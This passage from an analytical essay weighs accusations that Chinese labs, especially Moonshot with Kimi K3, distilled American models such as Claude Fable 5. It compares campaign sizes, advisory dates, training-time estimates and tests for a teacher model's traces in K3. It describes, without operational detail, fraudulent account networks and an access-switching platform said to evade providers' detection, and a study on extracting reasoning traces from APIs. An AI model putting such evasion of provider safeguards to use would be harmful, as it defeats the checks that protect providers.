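DeepSeek's R1 paper gives a rough idea of how much data is useful. It describes a set of about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train R1 and its small student models. The table compares this set with the campaigns and includes two further cases. Google also disclosed attacks in February, including one that sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic within ten days, according to Tom's Hardware.

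| Campaign | Reported by | Exchanges or requests | Relative to 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | over 13 million | 16 times |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February | over 3.4 million | 4 times |
| Moonshot, ten days | Anthropic, September | almost 300,000 | 37% |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | over 150,000 | 19% |
| Unnamed, against Gemini | Google, February | over 100,000 | 13% |
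| Partly linked to Moonshot, two days | OpenAI, September | about 16,000 | 2% |

The MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns in Anthropic's first disclosure were clearly large enough to matter, but one exchange does not necessarily yield one training example. DeepSeek selected its 800,000 training examples from a larger number of answers. A programming task may also take many exchanges, because the model reads files, runs code and corrects its mistakes. If the average task took 20 exchanges (an invented figure), MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 650,000 complete tasks, fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

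A small campaign can still be valuable. R1's own training began with only thousands of worked examples, so even 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning would be useful if most of them had succeeded. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude may also have helped it more than one would expect from their number, since some were grades it could use as rewards in training a model. But Anthropic gave no dates for the exchanges, so it's unclear which DeepSeek model they could have helped.

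The campaigns look tiny compared with a model's full training data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. The agencies cite billions of tokens for all six companies together, and 15 billion would be only 0.1% of V3's total. Distilled answers therefore can't have supplied most of these models' general knowledge. They could matter much more in the final stage of training, which shapes how a model reasons and answers and took less than 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. Whether distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development depends on how much of a model's ability comes from that stage, which token counts don't measure.

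### Whether the data improved a model

A provider can see that a company collected millions of answers, but its records don't show whether the company trained on them or how much it gained. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the student model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the computing power available to train on them. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to American models with far less computing power.

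The MiniMax campaign comes closest to one that outsiders can follow from start to finish. Anthropic found it while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic could then watch the launch of the MiniMax model that it believes the exchanges helped train, though it didn't name that model. The US agencies say that MiniMax distilled Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve its M2.

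This sequence supports the accusation, though less than it first appears to. The quick switch fits a company gathering training data from the best available teacher model, but engineers who use Claude to write software also tend to want the newest version. Nobody outside MiniMax knows how its model would have performed without Claude's answers. The cleanest test would be to train a second version without them and compare the two, which only MiniMax could do.

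A provider that catches a campaign early can still run a weaker test. Before the suspect model appears, the provider can record which skills the traffic targeted, predict that the model will improve most on those, and deposit the prediction with a third party. A correct prediction would be better evidence than an explanation devised after the launch, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because a company that collects coding data from Claude is presumably working on coding in other ways too. Anthropic's February post contains no such prediction. A later section covers another possibility, which is to look for the teacher model's writing patterns in the student model's text.

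In OpenAI's case, the requests peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The requests in that peak can't have helped to train the model as released, although the smaller number from early July might have. Business Today nevertheless suggested that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to develop K3. The next section covers the separate claim that K3 owed its abilities to Claude Fable 5.

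### The dates in the government's advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train "R1 and V3". Most of the twelve came out after both V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The last two also fall outside the period the agencies give, unless "mid-2025" includes August and September.

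The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released more models under the V3 name, including V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. V3.2 came out late enough to have been trained on outputs from every model on the list. R1's May update could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after it, so those two could only have contributed to later versions of V3.

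This reading explains the list but doesn't fit the agencies' other statements. They say R1 was released in early 2025, which means the original version. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data, citing the first V3 technical report for the figure. That objection applies only to data that DeepSeek collected before V3's release in December 2024. Perhaps the agencies combined evidence from several periods into one list and gave it the wrong dates.

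The advisory's list of models provides little evidence that the original R1 and V3 were distilled, because only GPT-4 and GPT-4o certainly existed in time. A third entry, "GPT-4 Mini", may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or to GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. None of these is a reasoning model, so their outputs would have been poor training data for the long step-by-step working that made R1 famous. OpenAI's o1, the most obvious candidate, is not on the list. DeepSeek could still have distilled an American model, since the agencies may hold unpublished evidence, and TechInformed reports that OpenAI and Microsoft opened an investigation soon after R1 came out. But the advisory does not establish that R1's performance in January 2025 came from one.

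Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have run on its own machines without a fraudulent account. At least one entry on the list is therefore not a sign that containment failed.

The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic's disclosure. SecureWorld notes that the agencies mention MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and refer to industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. Both details appeared in Anthropic's February post. Where the advisory and the post match this closely, they may amount to one source.

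### The replies, and the accusers' interests

In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema* that Moonshot had not publicly answered OpenAI's September accusation when The Register covered it.

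The US agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique. The dispute is over taking a competitor's outputs without permission. Playtech explains that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, so the conduct OpenAI describes would be a breach of contract, which is not the same as a crime. Critics also find the complaint ironic, since OpenAI trained its models on other people's work and is fighting publishers and authors in court over whether it was allowed to.

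American developers have also used each other's outputs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. If the practice is common, it doesn't explain well why one developer advances faster than the others.

Both accusers had money at stake. Asianet Newsable noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and investors will value them more highly if rivals' progress seems to depend on copying. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. It said that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress comes from American models. Other American companies opposed the hard line. Caixin Global describes a coalition against it, and Jensen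 Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, published a joint letter on 24 July. Nvidia also has a financial interest, because it sells the chips that export controls restrict.

Because of these interests, the accusers' interpretations deserve more doubt than their counts. Anthropic would risk a lot by inventing 13 million exchanges or falsely claiming to have identified particular researchers, because a leak or lawsuit could expose the lie. It risks much less by describing ambiguous traffic as distillation, or by saying that distillation explains "a significant part" of a rival's progress, a claim nobody can easily check.

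### Conversations bought from someone else

A developer can also obtain a model's answers without querying it, by buying them from someone else. Resellers and makers of apps that rely on the model handle both prompts and answers, and could keep copies and sell them. The buyer would get real conversations, while the provider would see only ordinary customer traffic, with no burst of repetitive prompts and no account that leads to the buyer. The buyer might also never have agreed to the provider's terms.

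It is unclear whether this trade exists on any scale, but the conditions for it do. SecureWorld describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to leading models at a fraction of the official price. They could make a profit by selling the conversations, though bulk subscriptions could also explain the low prices. Some collections of conversations are public and free, such as the chatbot conversations that Rinberg and colleagues used to test their defence against theft. The requests that Anthropic says Moonshot relayed from customers are an intermediate case. If real customers wrote them, they were probably more varied than prompts written for a training set, but they still passed through accounts that Anthropic could investigate.

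A developer that buys conversations can't choose the questions, so it may get thousands of requests for help with emails and few of the hard problems it wants. It also can't ask a newly released model questions that target a particular weakness in its own model. A developer with a specific gap to fill therefore still has a reason to query the model directly, and that is the activity a provider can detect.

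The possibility of such purchases makes a clean traffic record less reassuring. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer distilled a model, and that the provider would catch 80% of direct campaigns. If every distiller had to query the model directly, finding nothing would lower the probability to 17%. If half bought their data instead, and the provider could not detect purchases, finding nothing would lower it only to 38%.

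## Kimi K3: did a sudden jump show a leak?

Before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Anthropic had accused the company of collecting 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. K3 scored close to the best American models on several tests. Within a week, the White House said that Moonshot had distilled one of them, Claude Fable 5, and much of the dispute is about dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
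| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches it off because of US export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces K3 and offers it through its own service |
| 22 July | The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights |

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation on X. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", but he did not publish that information. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had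 used others in Thailand, probably for training.

### How large the jump was

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index. That was 13 points more than Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, and 6 more than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model. K3 ranked third overall, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the models on two of Artificial Analysis's tests of office work, using the scores available at K3's launch.

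| Model | GDPval-AA v2 | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1760 | 1583 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1748 | 1495 |
| Kimi K3 | 1668 | 1547 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1600 | 1354 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1514 | 1260 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1190 | 815 |

These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, K3's work would win about 37% of comparisons with Fable 5's and 94% of comparisons with K2.6's. AA-Briefcase is a private test, so the improvement in this kind of work seems real.

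Some commentators concluded that the United States had lost its lead, as in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot AI claimed less, saying in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use.

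K3's rise looks much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used Epoch's early test results and some of Moonshot's to estimate K3's score at 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch does not appear to have published an official score since.

On this index, K3's estimated score of 155.5 was only slightly above the trend. Epoch scored two Chinese open models from April 2026 at 149.9 and 151.6. At 14 points a year, three more months would add 3.5 points, so a rough projection for July is 153.4 to 155.1. K3's estimated score is at most about two points above the lower projection, and the lower end of its interval is inside the projected range.

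The estimated lag also depends on the index. By scaling01's calculation, K3 was 1.5 months behind the American models on Artificial Analysis's index but 5.3 months behind on the ECI. K3 is strongest at short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools, and these make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

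The ECI estimate's interval covers nearly four months of progress, so there could have been a modest jump within it. Neither a score on the trend nor a steady lag rules out distillation. But because K3's general score is on the trend, it is little evidence that anything new happened in June or July, when Fable 5 was available.

### How long K3 took to train

The number of operations needed to train a model is approximately:

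$$C\approx 6\times N\times T$$

*N* is the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token, and *T* is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from using about two operations per parameter to compute a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but only 104 billion active ones. It is a mixture-of-experts model that selects 16 of 896 sub-networks for each token. Moonshot's announcement gave neither the number of training tokens nor the number of chips. If K3 trained on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek V3, the calculation is:

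$$C\approx 6\times(1.04\times10^{11})\times(3\times10^{13})\approx 1.9\times10^{25}$$

For V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴.

If Moonshot had 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, K3's main training run would have taken 22 days. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours imply that V3's chips managed only about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and at that speed K3's run would have taken two months. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions.

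| Training tokens | Days at 10¹⁵ operations per second | Days at V3's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 11 | 31 |
| 30 trillion | 22 | 61 |
| 50 trillion | 36 | 102 |

Moonshot did a lot more work on the model after the main run, according to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on the company's technical report. The developers fine-tuned the model on examples, then made nine specialised versions using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. They then trained a single model to imitate all nine. This last step is also called distillation, but the models being imitated were Moonshot's own.

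K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5's launch. With 30 trillion tokens and the faster chips, a main training run started on launch day would have left 15 days for everything else. At V3's speed, the run would not have finished by 16 July. Unless Moonshot had far more computing power than the calculation assumes, it must have begun the main run before Fable 5 was publicly available.

### The fifteen-day objection

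The only detailed reply from within Moonshot came from an employee, Randy Xian. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted his joke that the company had trained a new frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness World Record. Xian counted the 15 days from Fable 5's return on 1 July and left out its first release, which gave Moonshot about three more days of possible access and, more importantly, three more weeks to use whatever it collected.

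NDTV reported that a pseudonymous commentator, ChrisGPT, claimed Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. Nobody has confirmed this, but it fits the training estimate. Moonshot says that late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising chip software, but it gives no dates.

These arguments make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but they do not rule out that it added some of those answers near the end of training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model. By the formula above, training K3 once on that many tokens would take 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, which a thousand chips running at V3's speed could do in two hours.

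Collecting the answers would take longer. The ten-day campaign that Anthropic later attributed to Moonshot averaged about 30,000 requests a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 90,000 answers from Fable 5 in June and about 540,000 by K3's launch. Epoch AI guesses that MiniMax got 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. If Fable's exchanges were as long, Moonshot could have collected 0.7 billion tokens in June and roughly 4 billion by launch. The exchanges may have been much shorter, since the US agencies put the total for all six Chinese companies only in the billions of tokens, but 4 billion is not an absurd amount.

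The order of the later training stages limits what such a late addition could achieve. If Moonshot added Fable's answers during the first fine-tuning, it would have had to repeat the reinforcement learning that followed, which is probably the expensive part. It could instead have added them in a short final stage, or used Fable to grade K3's attempts. Moonshot had five weeks to do this with the June answers, and at most two with any collected in July.

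The window may extend past the launch. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks, K3 scored 37.6 in the announcement and 41.0 in the model card released with the weights, while Fable 5's score stayed at 43.3. Moonshot didn't explain the increase, which could reflect more training or only a change in how the testers ran the model.

Xian's reply therefore answers a stronger claim than the one Kratsios made. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, which would be true even if Fable supplied only a few thousand examples in July. That would still break Anthropic's rules but would explain very little of K3's performance.

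### What older Claude models could supply

The timing is consistent with distillation from earlier versions of Claude, since Anthropic reported the 3.4 million exchanges five months before K3 came out. K3 also improved a great deal in several of the skills that those exchanges covered. But Moonshot advertised K3 mainly for long programming projects and office work, so it was presumably trying to improve those skills by every available means. The overlap between the exchanges and the improvements is therefore only weak evidence that the exchanges helped.

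The benefit of distillation is hard to estimate. Epoch AI examined Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. On a mathematics test, these models matched or beat models that had used hundreds of times more computing power, but on graduate-level science questions the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3's developers used distillation among other methods and needed a sixth as many tokens as comparable models. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but not tenfold.

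Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, even a threefold saving would be worth about seven months of progress, more than K3's entire estimated lag on the ECI. Distillation could therefore matter a lot without producing a visible break in the trend, though both estimates are too uncertain to show how much Moonshot gained.

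In *Kimi K3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert argues that distillation contributed relatively little at most, and that K3's quality came from good execution on data, architecture and training. He bases this on Moonshot's published material and a visit to the company, whose culture he admired, but he had no access to its training data.

His better argument, as Epoch AI relates it, is that a model needs large amounts of its own trial and error, through reinforcement learning, to reason well in many different settings, so imitation alone isn't enough. A teacher's answer can show a student model how to lay out a solution or when to use a tool, but not how to recover from its own mistakes, which may differ from the teacher's. Moonshot appears to have done this kind of training on a large scale. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered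 Its Way to the Frontier*, its reinforcement learning used 51 million microVM sandboxes (small isolated virtual computers in which the model could attempt tasks), 15 times the number of exchanges in Anthropic's accusation.

The two methods can also strengthen each other. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Suppose, for illustration, a model solves a hard type of task once in 1,000 attempts, and training on a small set of Claude's solutions raises this to once in ten. The developer then gets 100 times as many successes from the same number of sandboxes. A large reinforcement-learning programme therefore isn't evidence that the developer did without a teacher model.

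Distillation also happens in the other direction. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. K2.5 was open-weight, so Thinking Machines did not need to get past a provider's restrictions.

### What size explains

K3 is much larger than its predecessors, with 2.8 trillion parameters compared with 1 trillion for every Kimi model from K2 to K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. A larger model can store more knowledge, and developers have known for years that increasing size and training together improves performance.

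The total parameter count exaggerates how much computing power K3's training used, because that depends on active parameters. K3 has 104 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 times as many operations as training V3. This is still fewer than the 2.7 × 10²⁵ that Epoch estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024. K3 is thus large for an open model but used little computing power for one that competes with the leading models of 2026.

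Moonshot says that changes to the architecture, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. This claim is unremarkable, since Ho and colleagues estimated an average sixfold improvement per year. The figure also doesn't separate research from distillation, because the data changes could include adding answers from Claude. The architecture is easier to check because Moonshot has published the code for several components. Lambert also traces K3's new attention method, which determines how the model relates different parts of a text, to an earlier Moonshot paper and to academic work from 2024.

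K3's knowledge scores are better evidence that size mattered. Artificial Analysis found that K3 answered 46% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a factual test, up from 33% for K2.6. A few billion tokens of Claude's answers are unlikely to have supplied that much general knowledge, and Epoch notes that distilled models tend to be weak at recalling facts. More parameters and a longer main training run are a more likely explanation for the gain.

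Moonshot also charges more for K3, at $15 per million output tokens compared with $4 for K2.6. Artificial Analysis calculated an average cost per task of $0.94 for K3, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Distillation alone could have improved a model of K2.6's size without making it more expensive to run. Moonshot achieved at least part of K3's improvement by building a larger and more expensive model, which does not require a leak.

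### What restricted chips would show

If Moonshot bought GB300 chips, it or its suppliers evaded American export controls, but this would not mean that it copied anyone's model. Chips make independent progress more likely, which is one reason for restricting them.

Evidence that Moonshot had restricted chips can therefore weaken the case that distillation explains K3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that Moonshot used distillation and, independently, a 50% chance that it had a large stock of advanced chips. A developer has a 10% chance of producing a model as good as K3 with neither advantage, a 60% chance with one and an 80% chance with both. After K3 appears, the probability that Moonshot used distillation rises to 67%. If investigators then prove that Moonshot had the chips, that probability falls to 57%, because the chips explain some of K3's quality.

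However, the two advantages may not be independent, because a company willing to evade export controls may also be more willing to open fraudulent accounts. That would raise the probability of distillation again, but this reasoning relies on Moonshot's character and provides little evidence about how K3 works.

The number of chips also matters, but press accounts of Kratsios's statement do not give it. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 500 chips would need more than 14 months for the 30-trillion-token run, while 10,000 would need three weeks. A few smuggled servers could have helped with experiments or serving customers, but could not have done the main training run in time.

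Using GB300s in Thailand is different from importing them into China. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, points out in The Decoder that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, which he thinks makes part of the export restrictions pointless. Proof that Moonshot rented chips abroad would therefore not establish smuggling unless the rental itself broke a rule. Patel also credits Moonshot's small team with research good enough to make up for much of its shortage of computing power.

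Moonshot's publications don't identify the chips it trained on. Tom's Hardware found that the launch announcement mentions Nvidia's H200 and L20 and an unnamed alternative, but only as hardware used to run K3 and other models on test tasks. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account (Stan, 2026, *White House*), but his company would face awkward questions if its restricted chips had reached Moonshot.

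Purchase records, serial numbers and data-centre invoices could show that Moonshot had the chips and when it got them. Investigators would also need records of which jobs ran on the chips to connect them to K3. Even then, these records would explain how Moonshot had enough computing power to train K3, but not where the training data came from.

### The best case for each side

The White House may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing its sources. Its claim about a platform that switches between methods of access is specific and resembles the networks of resellers and fraudulent accounts that Anthropic had described in February. Anthropic later reported one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, so at least one attempt on that class took place. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports another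 sign, that K3 sometimes called itself Claude, which the next section examines.

Anthropic would have the records needed to confirm the accusation, but neither it nor Moonshot had commented officially when ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？ 米高官が主張* (2026) covered the story. Moonshot denied the accusation later in July.

The best case for Moonshot rests on the training time, K3's ordinary position on the ECI trend, and the company's published code and technical report, which describe a serious research programme. Fortune reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said at the World Economic Forum earlier in the year that the company could not simply add computing power and so had to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency. This explains well how Moonshot could have built K3, but published code can't show what was in the training data.

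Several experts quoted by Shen objected that the government had offered no justification and that copyright does not protect a model's output. The copyright objection concerns whether distillation is theft and has no bearing on whether Moonshot used it.

Moonshot probably used answers from some version of Claude, judging by the February accusation and how common the practice is. Fable 5 may have contributed late in the process, but it is unlikely to account for much of K3's ability. Size, reinforcement learning and better architecture could have produced most of the improvement.

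Both sides could provide evidence instead of more statements. Anthropic or the government could publish the number and dates of the Fable requests they attribute to Moonshot, with a sample of the prompts. Moonshot could let a neutral laboratory test a version of K3 saved before 9 June. If that version scored nearly as well as the final one, Fable could not have contributed much. The laboratory would need independent proof of the file's date, such as a cloud company's storage records, because Moonshot could easily change the date on its own copy.

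## Traces of a teacher model in a student's text

Outsiders don't have Anthropic's records or Moonshot's training data, but they can examine K3's output. A model trained on a teacher's answers may pick up the teacher's name, style and common phrases along with its skills. Tests that compare weights would miss these traces.

### Asking the model its name

Shortly after K3's launch, a screenshot circulated in which the model introduced itself as Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis of how often this happened. By his count, K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers (15%), while the Qwen and GPT models he tested for comparison never did in 48 answers each. If K3 and one of those models were equally prone to the mistake, all seven cases would come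 from K3 less than 1% of the time. But that calculation assumes the answers are independent, and most of the seven came from a single wording of the question.

Greenblatt also used prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues. K3 then produced identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which programmers use to request a specific version of Claude. According to Greenblatt, real Claude models never call themselves by these identifiers. K3 might therefore have learned them from records of programs calling Claude, which include them, rather than from ordinary chats.

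Programmers type the identifier into their code, though, and much of that code is public. The identifier also appears in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a complaint posted on a Google developer forum before K3's launch. The user said that Claude had stated the identifier in Anthropic's own chat service, so some chat logs contain it too. K3's training data evidently included text with this identifier, but Moonshot could have got that text from the open web.

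Many models get their own names wrong. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey of 102 models, each given 56 questions and greetings in English and Chinese. Either 36 or 38 of them (the text gives both figures) identified as another model at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. Few people would take this as evidence that Anthropic had trained it on DeepSeek's answers. In a similar survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, about 8% of answers to short questions gave the wrong name, and an OpenAI model introduced itself in French as Google Assistant.

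A single wrong name is therefore weak evidence that a model was distilled from a rival. If none of the models in the larger survey had learned from a rival, the likelihood ratio would be below 3 even if every distilled model misnamed itself. A wrong name would then raise a 10% suspicion of distillation to at most 25%. Some of the surveyed models probably did learn from rivals, so the true ratio could be higher. A model that often calls itself Claude in English is also more unusual than one that misnames itself once in Chinese.

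The innocent explanation is that the web is full of conversations with chatbots, and a model trained on them learns that an AI assistant usually has a name like ChatGPT or Claude. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* supports this with tests of base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. When these models named themselves, most of them mainly gave GPT's name, but Claude's share was larger in the newer ones. A developer can train a model not to use a particular name. In its hidden reasoning, K3 mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic as a creator it should avoid naming. Moonshot may therefore have trained it mainly not to call itself ChatGPT, which would leave Claude as the name it was most likely to give by mistake.

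A student model trained on Claude's outputs might still call itself Claude after its developer replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout the data, which sceptics say a developer who was really copying Claude would do. The student learns to write like Claude, may also have learned from web text how Claude writes, and could give Claude's name because its own style matches Claude's. This would explain why *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* found less transfer from the newest GPT and Claude models, whose style differs more from the chatbot text that dominates older web data.

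Training on a teacher's answers makes a student more likely to use the teacher's name. In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, it raised the rate by an average of 17.1 percentage points compared with training the same student on human text, but the effect depended heavily on the student. A DeepSeek model readily took on Claude's name, while OpenAI's gpt-oss was largely unaffected by text from Claude or Gemini. A Qwen model trained on GPT's answers gave GPT's name 25 percentage points less often than before, so the name a student gives can be misleading evidence of who its teacher was.

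Even if K3's use of Claude's name comes from distillation, it isn't evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable 5. Kimi K2.5, which came out before Fable, gave a wrong name in 39% of its answers in the survey of 102 models, and introduced itself as Claude when the user only typed "hi". K3's rate was lower. In addition, the identifier K3 produced belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, an older model.

The symptom is also easy to remove. In another test on 17 July, K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers. On 20 July the same testers tried 40 times through the same service and got no such answer, presumably because Moonshot had changed something. The published weights are better for this kind of test, because Moonshot can't alter copies that other people have downloaded.

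### Telling the model that it is Claude

A model trained on a lot of Claude's text might learn to imitate Claude as a separate character, much as it can imitate Sherlock Holmes. If so, an instruction that begins "You are Claude" should make it answer as that character. The researchers who ran the July name test tried this on seven models, changing only the identity in the instructions and comparing the answers.

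GLM-5.2 changed a lot when told that it was Claude. In situations that rewarded lying, it used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 42% of its answers, up from 12% normally. The real Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88% of its answers with such phrases, while GPT-5.2 never did. In this role, GLM-5.2 also overused "I appreciate", writing it in 61% of answers, compared with 1% for the real Claude. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned a caricature of Claude, which it could have picked up from what people write about Claude or from Claude's own answers.

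The instruction barely changed K3's style. K3 used Claude's honesty phrases in 11% of its answers either way, and its punctuation habits were closer to GPT-5.2's. It accepted the name Claude in only half the attempts, although most other models took on almost any identity they were given.

This result could mean that Moonshot blended Claude's answers so thoroughly into K3's ordinary manner that no separate character remained, or that it used few of them. K3 and GPT-5.2 were both about as honest as Claude in these situations, so honesty can't identify K3's teacher.

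*On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, quotes Jan Betley on a more distinctive match. Betley asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse. Like Claude, K3 gave a lower probability when the question was about investing in Anthropic. An unrelated assistant has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, so this is more interesting than a general likeness, but it is a single informal test.

### How predictable the teacher's words are

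A tester can also measure how well K3 predicts text that another model wrote. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) did this with passages of reasoning and answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$p=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(t_i\mid \text{question},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

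If *p* is one in a million, a model would need about a million attempts to reproduce the passage word for word. The study used passages of *k* = 16 tokens, roughly a dozen words, from answers to 30 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The table gives the typical number of attempts each model would need to reproduce the next 16 tokens. Each model was given the first 1% of Claude's reasoning on a question when tested on the reasoning, and all of that reasoning when tested on the answer.

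| Model | Claude's reasoning | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| GLM-5.2 | 10¹¹ | 10⁷ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10¹⁴ | over 10¹⁴ |
| Inkling | 10¹⁶ | over 10¹⁴ |

On the reasoning passages, K3 needed a million times fewer attempts than Inkling, the model from Thinking Machines, and ten thousand times fewer than DeepSeek V4 Flash. These large ratios come from small differences multiplied across tokens. K3's probability of 10⁻¹⁰ over 16 tokens is an average of about 24% per token, while Inkling's 10⁻¹⁶ is an average of 10%, so K3 gave Claude's tokens about 2.4 times the probability that Inkling did, on average.

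The same advantage over a passage of 1,000 tokens would produce a ratio of 10³⁷⁵. A ratio of one million over 1,000 tokens would mean an advantage of only 1.4% per token, which a slightly better model could easily have, so the ratio can't be interpreted without the length of the passage. Even with the length, it only measures how much better one model predicts the text than another. The likelihood ratio for a leak would have to compare how probable that result is with and without distillation.

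K3 needed ten billion attempts to reproduce a dozen words of Claude's reasoning, far too many for practical use, and the study found no evidence of verbatim memorisation. It reproduced answers more easily. Working only from its own reasoning, K3 needed as few as 100 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of a GPT-5.6 Sol answer to a competition mathematics problem, while no other model did so within 100 million. However, answers often contain stock phrases. In the published examples, several of Claude's answers begin with the heading "Setting Up the Problem", and a model that used the same heading would match the first few tokens without having seen those answers.

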